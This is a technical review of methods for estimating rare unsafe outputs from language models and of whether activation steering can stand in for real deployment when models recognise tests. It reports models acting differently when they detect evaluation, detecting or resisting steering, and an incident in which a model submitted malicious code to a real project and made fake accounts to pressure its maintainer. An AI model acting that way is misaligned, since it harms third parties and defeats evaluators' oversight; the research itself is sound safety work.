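KL = P × log(P/q) + (1 − P) × log((1 − P)/(1 − q))

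When every rollout fails, the right-hand side is −log q, so the original failure rate, q, could be calculated from the level at which KL divergence stops rising. If it levelled off at 9.2, the original model would fail about once in 10,000 attempts. A KL divergence of 0.6 at a weaker setting would then mean a failure rate of about 10 per cent.

Real amplification also changes which failing answers the model writes, and this raises the plateau. If the plateau rises by 2, the original rate will appear about seven times too small, so the researchers don't report this rate. They use the formula to draw an approximate curve, then look for runs of three consecutive intervals where the slope of the curve's logarithm varies by no more than 10 per cent. They take the most strongly amplified of these runs and use its most strongly amplified setting as the anchor. If no run qualifies, they relax the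 criteria. In the token example, they selected the settings from 3.0 to 4.5 with this scan, the same ones they had chosen by eye, and placed the anchor at 4.5.

### How the sampled failures give the slope

Counting failures at the anchor gives the failure rate there but not how fast the rate changes. ALE gets the slope from the probabilities of the failing texts. Suppose only two possible texts are failures, with probabilities of 6 per cent and 4 per cent, so the failure rate is 10 per cent. If a small increase in α raises the first probability by 2 per cent of its value and the second by 1 per cent, the failure rate rises by 1.6 per cent of its value, which is the average of the two changes weighted by each text's share of the failures.

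The relative change in a text's probability per unit of α is called its score. The slope of the log-rate is therefore the mean score of the failures:

slope of log P = average of G(y) over failing texts y

To calculate a text's score, let d(u) be the log-probability of token u in the original model minus its log-probability in the fine-tuned one. Then:

G(y) = Σ_t (d(y_t) − average d at step t)

The average weights each possible token by its current probability. Both models already compute these probabilities while the amplified model generates text, so computing the slope requires no further rollouts.

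Write α* for the anchor, P* for the measured failure rate there, s for the mean score of the failures and β for the target setting. The estimate is:

P(β) ≈ P* × exp((β − α*) × s)

In the earlier example of a choice between two tokens, the insecure token's logit is 7 lower in the original model and 9 lower in the fine-tuned one. At α = 2.5 the gap narrows to 2, so the failure rate is 11.9 per cent. Each failure has a score of 2 × (1 − 0.119), or 1.76. The formula predicts a failure rate of 0.15 per cent for the original model, but the true rate is 0.09 per cent.

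Every failure in this example has the same score, so a single one would give the exact slope. A line fitted to counts needs failures at two or more settings, and sampling error in each count affects the line's slope. In a comparison on 32 targets with equal numbers of judged rollouts, a four-setting fit in the style of Logit Path Extrapolation differed from the direct count by a median factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

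ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the rollouts at the anchor fail, if fewer than two fail, or if the slope is not positive. It also reweights the sampled failures by importance sampling as a cross-check.

### Forty-one comparisons with direct counts

The tests used fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. Of the 41 targets, 29 were short expressions like the token comparison or the choice between a safe and an unsafe function for reading data from a stranger. The other 12 were complete function bodies from CWEval, a benchmark that runs security tests on generated code. The original model failed too often on the function bodies, so the researchers used an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same fine-tuning run as the two models.

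ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets, including some with failure rates of only a few in 100,000. The median error was a factor of 1.36 for expressions and 1.39 for function bodies. The two worst estimates for function bodies were about eight times too low and five times too high.

These results are much better than those from sampling the target models directly. On a wider set of 49 expression targets, 1,024 direct rollouts found no failures for 30 of them. ALE also worked with much smaller batches. With 256 rollouts at the anchor, 39 of the 49 estimates were within a factor of three, and with 64 rollouts, 35 were.

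The direct counts are uncertain, because a target needed only five observed failures to be among the 41. For example, one direct count was 5 failures in 50,000 rollouts, which is compatible with any true rate from about 3 to 23 in 100,000. The five-failure minimum also excluded the rarest failures. All the evidence comes from one base model, a fixed set of prompts and short pieces of code.

### Why the log-rate can be straight

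Reichherzer and colleagues found the straight segment by measurement. A simpler kind of amplification shows what could produce it. Suppose that amplification tilts the probabilities of whole texts, as in the method of Dorman and colleagues:

p_α(x) = p(x) × exp(αS(x)) / Z(α)

Here p(x) is the original model's probability of text x, and S(x) is the logarithm of that probability divided by the fine-tuned model's. Z(α) is the sum of p(x) × exp(αS(x)) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If A(α) is the same sum over failing texts only, the failure rate is A(α)/Z(α), and so:

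log P = log A(α) − log Z(α)

Differentiating the logarithm of either sum gives the current average of S over the texts in that sum. Differentiating again gives the variance of S over those texts. Therefore:

slope of log P = mean S among failures − mean S among all texts

curvature of log P = variance of S among failures − variance of S among all texts

The log-rate follows a straight line wherever S varies as much among failures as among all texts. This is plausible when failing and secure answers differ in only one choice, as in the token comparison.

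Separating the failures from the other texts shows when the line must bend. Let g be the mean S among failures minus the mean among non-failures, and let V_fail and V_other be the two variances. Then:

slope of log P = (1 − P) × g

curvature of log P = (1 − P) × (V_fail − V_other − P × g²)

While P is small, only a difference between the two variances can bend the line. As P grows, the last term bends it downwards. The slope is 99 per cent of g at a failure rate of 1 per cent, but half of g at 50 per cent. If the failures include several kinds with very different values of S, V_fail is large and the line bends upwards.

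Even slight curvature in the trend can cause a large error when extrapolating over a long distance. In the token example, the anchor is 5.5 units from the fine-tuned model. A constant curvature of 0.1 over that distance would put the estimate off by a factor of about 4.5, and an error of 0.1 in the slope would put it off by a factor of 1.7.

These formulas are only approximate for the logit path, because it alters one token at a time. The probabilities at each step must add up to 1, so every unfinished text has its own normalising constant. For a related case, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that raising every next-token probability to a power and rescaling at each step does not generally give the same result as raising the probability of the whole text to that power. The two agree only if the product of the constants is the same for every text.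 According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), the whole-text version favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, while the token-by-token version favours tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

On the logit path, the mean score over all texts is zero, so the slope is still the mean score among failures minus the overall mean. The curvature, however, is now the variance of the scores among failures minus the per-token variances of d, summed over each failing text and then averaged over those texts. Equal variances in the simpler formula therefore make a straight line plausible but do not guarantee one.

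### Estimates that are too high because the anchor is near saturation

The choice between two tokens shows how much the anchor's position matters. The true failure rate at α = 0 is 0.091 per cent.

| Anchor | Failure rate at the anchor | Slope at the anchor | Predicted rate at α = 0 | Predicted rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 1.96 | 0.095% | 1.04 |
| 2.5 | 11.9% | 1.76 | 0.15% | 1.6 |
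| 3.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.5% | 17 |
| 4.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 8.5% | 93 |

The log of the failure rate flattens as failures become common, so a straight line extended from the flat part overestimates the lower rates. More rollouts would make the estimate of the slope there more precise, but the prediction would still be too high.

Reichherzer and colleagues found this problem in a CWEval task that handles URLs. At the anchor, 698 of 1,024 rollouts failed. Extrapolation would have overestimated the failure rates of the two checkpoints by factors of about 11 and 71. The slope at the anchor implied that the rate falls by about a third per unit of α, but the direct counts for the checkpoints, one unit apart, differed tenfold. ALE's rule against anchors with more than 50 per cent failures excludes this case, but the researchers added the rule after collecting the direct counts, so the case does not test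 it independently.

They also moved the anchor for 35 expression targets. When they moved it one unit further from the original model, only 6 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. When they moved it two units closer, ALE gave 31 estimates, 29 of them within a factor of three.

A cap at 50 per cent would not catch saturation at a lower rate. If an early choice limits the failure rate to 10 per cent and amplification does not affect that choice, an anchor at 8 per cent is already close to saturation. ALE's scan offers some protection, because KL divergence would level off too.

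Using log-odds would remove the bending caused by saturation. Under whole-text tilting, the log-odds have slope g and curvature V_fail − V_other, with no term that grows with P. An evaluator can get this slope from the same batch by dividing the slope of the log-rate by 1 − P. For the URL task, the published figures imply that a log-odds line would have been too high by factors of about 1.6 and 4.5, instead of 11 and 71.

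### Estimates that are too low because failures change form

A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's work described how a line can miss most of the failures. Suppose the model under evaluation calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, so its true rate of insults is 11 in a million. The less safe variant often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". In the table, each step that mixes in more of this variant makes "numbskull" ten times as common but leaves the rate of "buffoon" unchanged.

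| Steps towards the less safe variant | "Numbskull" per million | "Buffoon" per million | All insults per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 |

A line through the totals at steps 3 and 4 predicts about 1 insult per million at step 0, but the true rate is 11. At step 4, only one insult in a thousand is "buffoon", so the evaluator would see no sign of the error in the slope or curvature there. The bend in the curve occurs nearer step 0, where both kinds of insult are rare. Importance sampling would also give about 1 in a million if its sample contained no "buffoon".

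The commenter suggested limiting how far the less safe variant can raise the probability of any token above its value in the evaluated model. If the limits multiply to 1,000 over a whole reply, no failure can become more than 1,000 times as common. A failure rate of 2 per cent in the mixed model would mean that the evaluated model fails at least 20 times in a million. This gives a lower bound without assuming that the log-rate follows a straight line, but a loose limit makes the bound useless. For example, allowing every token to double in probability would give a multiplier of 2¹⁰⁰ over a 100-token reply. The commenter was unsure whether the log-rate would still follow a straight line if an evaluator combined these limits with extrapolation.

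ALE's worst underestimate came on a task where the form of the failure changed. The task was to convert a YAML file, a common format for settings, while rejecting malicious content. Fine-tuning had trained only the tokens that select the safe loading function. In the direct counts for two later checkpoints, the code in every failure called the safe function but did not catch the error that malicious content triggers. Reversing the fine-tuning brings back the unsafe function, but there is no obvious reason why it would make the uncaught error more common.

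For the later of these two checkpoints, the direct count was 8 failures in 100,000 rollouts, while ALE predicted about 1. For the earlier one, ALE's prediction was within 14 per cent of the count, but this looks like luck, because all five failures counted were of a kind that amplification probably does not make more common. An evaluator who cares only about the unsafe function might still prefer ALE's lower estimate for the later checkpoint, because the uncaught errors fail the benchmark's test without showing that the code loaded anything dangerous.

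Opposite errors can also cancel. In an encryption task, 30 per cent of rollouts failed at the anchor. ALE's estimate was 5 times too high for the earlier checkpoint but only 1.3 times too high for the later one. Its line fell about 125-fold between the two, while the direct rate fell only 33-fold, so the steeper fall offset most of the initial overestimate. A log-odds line from the same batch would have been about 2.2 times too high for the earlier checkpoint and 14 times too low for the later one. Correcting for saturation can therefore make an estimate worse if another error was offsetting the error from saturation.

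Extrapolating across prompts can also give forecasts that are too high or too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses a method that uses the ten riskiest prompts in a test set to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment. The method fits a line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each risk score. Its forecasts are usually too high, which errs on the side of safety, but they can be too low if users send a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the test set lacks.

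### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

Pernice and Aranguri found that extrapolation clearly beat importance sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with two versions of importance sampling on the same 41 targets and found that the better method depended on the task. One version reweights ALE's batch of failures. The other uses judged pilot rollouts to choose the best setting for each target, using Angell and colleagues' selection method.

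| Method | Median error, expressions | Median error, function bodies | Spread, function bodies | Judged rollouts | All rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| Reweighting ALE's batch | 1.35 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| Reweighting at a tuned setting | 1.19 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 | 76,800 |

The errors are factors, so a perfect estimate has an error of 1. The spread is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to direct count typically varies between targets. ALE needs far fewer judged rollouts than tuned importance sampling, but almost as many rollouts in total because of its scan. The saving matters when judging is expensive, as it is with human reviewers or a large judge model, but matters little when a parser can judge a rollout almost for free.

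The medians hide the largest differences. For six of the twelve function-body targets, the next table gives each estimate divided by the direct count.

| Target | Direct rate | ALE extrapolation | Reweighting ALE's batch | Reweighting at a tuned setting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later checkpoint | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0% |
| YAML, step 8 of training | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 | 0% |
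| YAML, step 9 of training | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 12% |
| Web tokens, later checkpoint | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Encryption, earlier checkpoint | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 90% |
| Regular expressions, later checkpoint | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 97% |

When coverage was low, reweighting could be wrong by a factor of more than 70. Most of these errors were underestimates, but one estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure carried a very large weight. Of the 12 targets, extrapolation was closest to the direct count for the five with coverage below 90 per cent, and one of the reweighting methods was closest for the other seven. An evaluator cannot use this pattern to choose a method in advance, because calculating coverage requires the target's failures.

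Extrapolation and reweighting also need different settings. On the expressions, importance sampling had its smallest median error, 1.19, at the settings tuned for it, but extrapolating from those settings was off by a median factor of 134. Extrapolation has to start from a setting on the straight part of the curve, while importance sampling needs a setting whose failures resemble the target's, even if that setting is near saturation. In the URL task where extrapolation would have been up to 71 times too high, both reweighting estimates were within 6 per cent of the direct counts.

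Importance sampling can also become unreliable when amplification is too strong. When the researchers sampled two units beyond ALE's anchor, all 35 reweighted estimates on expression targets were within a factor of three. At three units, the median error was only 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single answer had supplied 99 per cent of that target's estimate at two units, and it did not appear in the batch sampled at three.

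Pernice and Aranguri gave importance sampling a harder task, sampling directly from the less safe variant, at the far end of the path, without looking for a better setting. Replies to harmful requests also tend to be longer than the expressions, which Reichherzer and colleagues capped at 48 tokens. Longer replies can have more extreme weights, and Pernice and Aranguri did not use the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to limit those weights. Their result is therefore evidence against untuned importance sampling on long replies, but little evidence about the carefully tuned version. Reichherzer and colleagues did not test the full version either, since they used only its method for choosing a setting.

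The two studies also scored the methods differently. AUROC merely treats requests with estimates of zero as tied, but an estimate of zero is infinitely wrong when error is measured as the ratio between the true rate and the estimate. Parulekar and Liu found that the penalty for underestimates can decide which method ranks first. They propose a score that stays finite for estimates of zero and lets the evaluator set that penalty. On the function bodies, importance sampling that reweighted ALE's batch had a smaller median error than ALE, but an evaluator mainly worried about large underestimates would probably still prefer ALE.

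Neither study included the weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, which doesn't require a second model or a straight-line trend. They prove that its estimates are correct on average no matter how it groups the unfinished texts, although poor grouping makes the estimates less precise.

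## Can a steered model stand in for a circumstance that cannot be staged?

Reichherzer and colleagues could check their estimates by running the target model directly. Evaluators have no such check for circumstances they cannot reproduce. The main example is deployment, where the people using the model are not testing it. If the model recognises the evaluator's scenarios as tests, running it more often only shows how it behaves when it recognises a test.

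Evaluators usually look for signs that a model recognises a test in the reasoning it writes before its answer, but a model can stop mentioning tests while still recognising them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, up from 12.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unasked only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

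When a circumstance cannot be staged, a common proposal is sideways inference, in which the evaluator steers the model away from "test" and towards "deployment" and observes what it does.

### A target that is not on the axis

In the Python case, the targets were settings on the intervention axis, 0 and −1. Deployment is not a setting. It is a different input to the unaltered model, and the evaluator has to assume that some setting α* reproduces its effect:

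behaviour(test scenario, steered by α*) = behaviour(same situation in real use, unsteered)

A steered model can stand in for a circumstance that cannot be staged if steering puts it in the same internal state as real use would, at least in every respect that affects the behaviour. The evaluator also has to know the steering strength α*.

Suppose a model falsifies records in 2 per cent of rollouts without steering, and in 4, 8 and 16 per cent at steering strengths of α = 1, 2 and 3, so that the curve is perfectly log-linear. If real use corresponds to α = 1, the true rate is 4 per cent, and if it corresponds to α = 3, the true rate is 16 per cent. But the steering vector might also weaken the model's general caution, which real use would leave intact, and then the true rate could still be 2 per cent. More rollouts would measure the curve more precisely but would not help us choose between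 these rates, because the choice depends on where real use falls on the curve.

Setting α* to remove every trace of suspicion is not obviously right either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. Models sometimes treat real work as a simulation, so a steered model that never does so differs from the deployed one.

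### Models trained to mark what they recognise

Researchers can test the assumption on a model organism, a model trained to have a known property. Hua and colleagues built one for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model adds type hints (optional notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. It also treats any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Hua and colleagues built their steering vectors from pairs of prompts that describe the situation as either an evaluation or deployment. Steering towards deployment reduced the type hints.

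This is the right kind of test because the researchers knew how the model organism behaves when it does not recognise an evaluation. It shows that steering can weaken a link between recognising an evaluation and a harmless coding habit. But the researchers had trained in both the habit and a cue for it, so the result is weaker evidence about links that form by accident in ordinary training. Those links may involve many features of the prompt at once.

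Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that recognises test-like cues without being trained on a specific trigger. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing X100, a fictional family of models that add § to a reply whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited reasoning to suppress remarks about tests. The § serves as a marker that the model has recognised a test, regardless of what it writes in its reasoning.

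The table gives the percentage of replies with the marker. In every column, the system prompt (standing instructions before the user's request) identifies the model as an X100. The middle columns add a sentence about the situation, and the last two add Hua and colleagues' vector instead.

| Prompts | No addition | Told "evaluation" | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment |
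|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| EvalAwareBench (recognition of tests) | 11.7 | 70.8 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 56.4 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

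Whether steering works less well than prompting, as Donnelly and colleagues conclude, depends on the sentence used in the prompt. Steering towards deployment lowered the marker rate more than the sentence mentioning "deployment" did on all 14 sets of prompts they compared. The sentence denying an evaluation lowered it further still, to below 1 per cent on every set. The researchers suggest that a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time, so the first sentence does not rule out an evaluation.

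Steering fails most visibly on MMLU, where the organism is almost certain to write the marker without steering. Steering cuts the odds of a marker roughly 30-fold on both MMLU and HarmBench. On HarmBench the rate falls from 5 per cent to almost nothing, but on MMLU it falls only from 99.7 per cent to 90.6. An evaluator who calibrates a steering coefficient on prompts that arouse mild suspicion may therefore find that it has little effect on the most obvious tests.

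WildChat, the dataset here closest to real use, shows the opposite problem. The unsteered organism marks 14.8 per cent of its replies, and steering cuts this to 0.9 per cent, so the steered organism is less suspicious than the unsteered organism is when answering real people. However, some WildChat users were trying to break a model's safeguards, so some of the unsteered organism's suspicion may be warranted.

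The marker mostly tracks signs of an exam question, such as a fixed answer format. On safety tests, the original Qwen model tends to mention signs that the user is probing its intentions, but the marker does not track these. In two sets of agentic tasks, where the model uses tools over several steps, the organism wrote the marker in only 6.3 and 0.4 per cent of replies, even when told that it was under evaluation. The organism therefore offers little evidence about steering in agentic safety tests, where evaluators most want to use steering.

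### A direction that pushes well can read badly

An evaluator might try to confirm the match by measuring recognition in the activations. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict from the organism's activations which replies would carry the marker. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, so none contained information about what § meant. They scored the detectors by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

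Hua and colleagues' vector was the best they found for steering, but just before the organism began its reasoning, it predicted the marker with a score of only 0.48 on WildChat and 0.49 on EvalAwareBench. It scored 0.93 on BBH, but prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this difference alone predicts the marker with a score of 0.97. The best of ten such directions had a median score of 0.66 over four sets of prompts. The best of 22 readings from another method, which translates activations into likely words, had a median of 0.72. Both medians are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many attempts.

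Steering along a direction can change recognition even if natural differences in recognition lie mostly elsewhere in the activations. A low reading along the steering vector therefore does not prove that the model is in its deployment state. Steering lowers that reading almost automatically, as it did with Jeong's emotion vectors.

### The same steering, opposite effects

The marker shows what the organism recognises, but evaluators want to know how a model behaves. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, measured harmful actions in three models with about 32 billion parameters each. They trained a classifier on the models' activations to distinguish passages of reasoning that mentioned a possible test from passages that did not. They then edited the models' weights along the direction the classifier had learned,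 changing the 800 rows of the weight matrices that were already most closely aligned with it.

On HarmBench, steering all three models away from test awareness removed every remark they made about being tested. The researchers then gave the models 150 harmful tasks in two versions. One task, for example, was to forge a transcript for either Stanford University or "Test University". The researchers counted how often the models made the requested tool call.

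These pairs partly test the stand-in assumption, because the real-sounding version shows how the unsteered model acts when one obvious sign of a test is missing. If steering reproduces that circumstance, the steered model's rate on hypothetical tasks should match the unsteered model's rate on real-sounding ones.

| Model | Hypothetical tasks, unsteered | Hypothetical tasks, steered away from awareness | Real-sounding tasks, unsteered |
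|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 69.7% | 53.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 68.0% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 12.0% |

Steering moved QwQ's rate halfway to its rate on the real-sounding tasks, and the distilled model's about three fifths of the way, although the latter change amounts to only eight tasks. It moved Qwen3's rate 30 percentage points in the wrong direction. The comparison is imperfect because a task that names a real university is still a test, and the name might also affect compliance by making the harm more concrete. Still, an evaluator with only the steered results would have badly misjudged how Qwen3 responded to the real-sounding tasks.

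One explanation is that a model that recognises a test may infer that someone is judging its conduct, which gives it a reason to refuse, or that nothing in the scenario is real, which gives it a reason to comply. Järviniemi and colleagues separate the two because the first can make a test underestimate misbehaviour and the second can make a test overestimate it. Abdelnabi and Salem trained their classifier only on the first, but steering along it also changed the second. In QwQ, remarks that a scenario was hypothetical fell from 32.0 to 7.3 per cent on one set of prompts. A single vector that removes both inferences could raise or lower compliance, depending on which had more influence on the model.

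By contrast, Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing remarks about tests in the reasoning text of open reasoning models had at most small effects on their answers. Steering can also change a model's recognition of a test when the reasoning text never mentions it, so this result and the steering result can both be right.

Anthropic's system cards have begun to report test recognition measured inside the model. One of the directions that Donnelly and colleagues tested came from the card for Claude Opus 4.7, and that direction scored below chance on WildChat. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its behavioural audit, and a judge scored them. In 43 per cent of them, the evidence linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.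 The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little information about the size or even the direction of the effect on behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem's results make this a serious omission. Without knowing the direction of the effect, a reader cannot tell whether recognition in those 43 per cent of transcripts makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

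### States that no text would produce

Steering may also put the model in a state that neither a test nor real use would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares natural activations with altered ones for three common methods, including adding a mean difference. All three produced activations outside the natural distribution, even when the outputs were as intended.

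They also built a small network in which this misleads the researcher. Inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean difference, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The next layer has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network answers A if their outputs add up to more than zero.

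One of these units adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two. This gives zero for both A inputs and a negative number for both B inputs, so the unit is always inactive on natural activations. Adding the mean difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now receives 0.5 and becomes active, while the other two output zero. The network answers A, as the researcher hoped, but it does so through a unit that no real A input activates.

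This is not visible in the response curve. If we multiply the vector by α, the total output stays at zero up to α = 2/3 and then rises steadily. An evaluator would see a monotone curve that crosses to the intended answer. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation back into the range spanned by real A inputs, the effect disappeared.

Combining parts of two natural activations can also produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. An evaluator who steers a contrived scenario towards "deployment" makes the same kind of combination. The activations keep the signs of a test but gain the state that normally occurs when those signs are absent, and the model may never have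 been in both conditions at once during training.

Some changes made by such interventions are harmless to a claim about behaviour because later layers ignore them entirely. An evaluator can also measure how far steered activations lie from natural ones and choose the weakest steering that works. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained an intervention to keep activations near natural ones, which cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without losing accuracy. They caution that such training lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

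Coherent text from a steered model does not rule out abnormal internal computation. Strong enough steering makes the text incoherent, but the small network gives an ordinary answer even though it reaches that answer by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues also extend the network so that the same change has no visible effect in some contexts and flips the answer in others. A steering vector that leaves everyday conversation intact could therefore still distort behaviour in the scenario of interest.

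### Models that notice the push

A steered model might detect the steering and infer that it is being tested, which would defeat the purpose. That inference would be reasonable, because users do not normally inject vectors into a model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) injected vectors for known concepts and asked models about their internal states. In some scenarios, the models noticed the injection and named the concept.

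*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later found the same ability in open models, which detected injections at moderate rates and never reported one when there was none. Removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by 53 per cent. Evaluators who weaken refusals to see more failures may therefore also make injections easier for the model to detect.

A model may also register an injection without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) steered a model during the first turn of a conversation, removed the vector, and asked the model about the injection in the next turn. The middle layers could show signs of detection even when the sampled answers did not. A more informative prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.2 per cent. A denial under the plain prompt was therefore poor evidence that the model had not registered the injection.

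There are good reasons to doubt that a steered model would notice the steering and conclude that it is being tested. In these experiments, the researchers asked about injections, but a model working on a task is not asked about them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that detection does not depend on which concept is injected. A model that notices only that something is unusual has less reason to conclude that someone is testing it. A vector that suppresses thoughts of tests might also suppress this conclusion.

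A model that can detect steering does not necessarily resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to detect injected steering vectors, and the best caught 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. The trained models were more easily steered than the originals on both factual and safety benchmarks. They detected new kinds of vectors only when these pointed in directions similar to those used in training, so they had not learned to detect disturbances in general. These results do not show what a model without this training would infer from being steered during a safety test. An evaluator could look for such inferences by checking whether steering with a vector unrelated to tests or tampering makes the model mention either more often.

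### Models that recover, and pushes that would work in any direction

Some models recover from steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off the topic of a question. In 3.8 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B stopped mid-answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and went back to the question. Smaller models did so less often. The researchers found 26 internal features connected with this recovery, and switching them off made repeated attempts at an answer 25 per cent less common.

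If recoveries occur at random, they barely matter. With a true steered rate of 10 per cent, losing 3.8 per cent of the rollouts would lower the measured rate to about 9.6 per cent. But if a model recovers precisely when it is about to do something harmful, a true rate of 4 per cent could appear as 0.2 per cent. Steering towards deployment leaves the answer on topic, so the model has less to correct and may recover less often. An evaluator can count explicit recoveries in the transcripts, but would miss resistance that leaves no trace in the text.

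Conversely, a push can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether the model recognises a test. Suppose steering away from "test" raises misbehaviour from 2 to 8 per cent, but equally large pushes in random directions raise it to 7. Most of the increase would then come from disturbing the model. Safety training may be more fragile than other abilities, in which case almost any disturbance would seem to reveal hidden misconduct. Random pushes can serve as a control for this. Vu and Nguyen's random rotations are a reassuring example, since they left refusal almost unchanged in most models.

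If awareness of being tested controls the behaviour, steering towards it and away from it should have opposite effects. QwQ fits this pattern. When Abdelnabi and Salem steered it towards awareness on real-sounding tasks, its rate of harmful actions rose from 36.2 to 56.3 per cent, and when they steered it away, the rate fell to 28.8 per cent. Qwen3 fits less well, because its rate rose in both cases, from 20.1 per cent to 22.2 per cent when steered towards awareness and to 41.8 per cent when steered away. The smaller rise is only about three tasks and could easily be chance. Abdelnabi and Salem read the larger one as evidence that awareness had been holding the model back. Damage to its refusals would also explain it, particularly as they allowed coefficients up to five times as large when steering away.

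### Telling the model instead

An evaluator can avoid unnatural activations by telling the model that the situation is real, because the activations then come from ordinary text. But real users seldom say this, so the statement may look like part of a test. It may also act as an instruction. Donnelly and colleagues' organism had learned to write § only during evaluations, so telling it that it was not being evaluated came close to telling it to leave § out.

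AISI tried the approach after a real incident in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the maintainer as part of the exercise.

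Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that run with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. They took a summary from just before the malicious submission and made up to 16 edits to it, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They tested nine different numbers of edits, with 25 rollouts for each. In separate copies, they asked the model directly about the situation.

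The factual edits changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack but did not stop it from attacking. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet with 16 edits it continued the attack in all 25 rollouts, which puts the true rate above about 86 per cent. When the researchers also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, the number fell to 3 of 25.

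A model's answers may not show whether steering has worked. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer and then act as if it were false. How many models show this gap between answer and action depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

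Two explanations fit the replay. The model's belief about whether the target is real may have little influence on this behaviour, in which case changing that belief by any method would make little difference. Or the edits may have changed the model's answer to a direct question without changing what guided it during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. They found that Mythos 5 often returned to the conclusion that the target was simulated, on weak evidence. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. When they asked it about the maintainer after every turn, it became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on.

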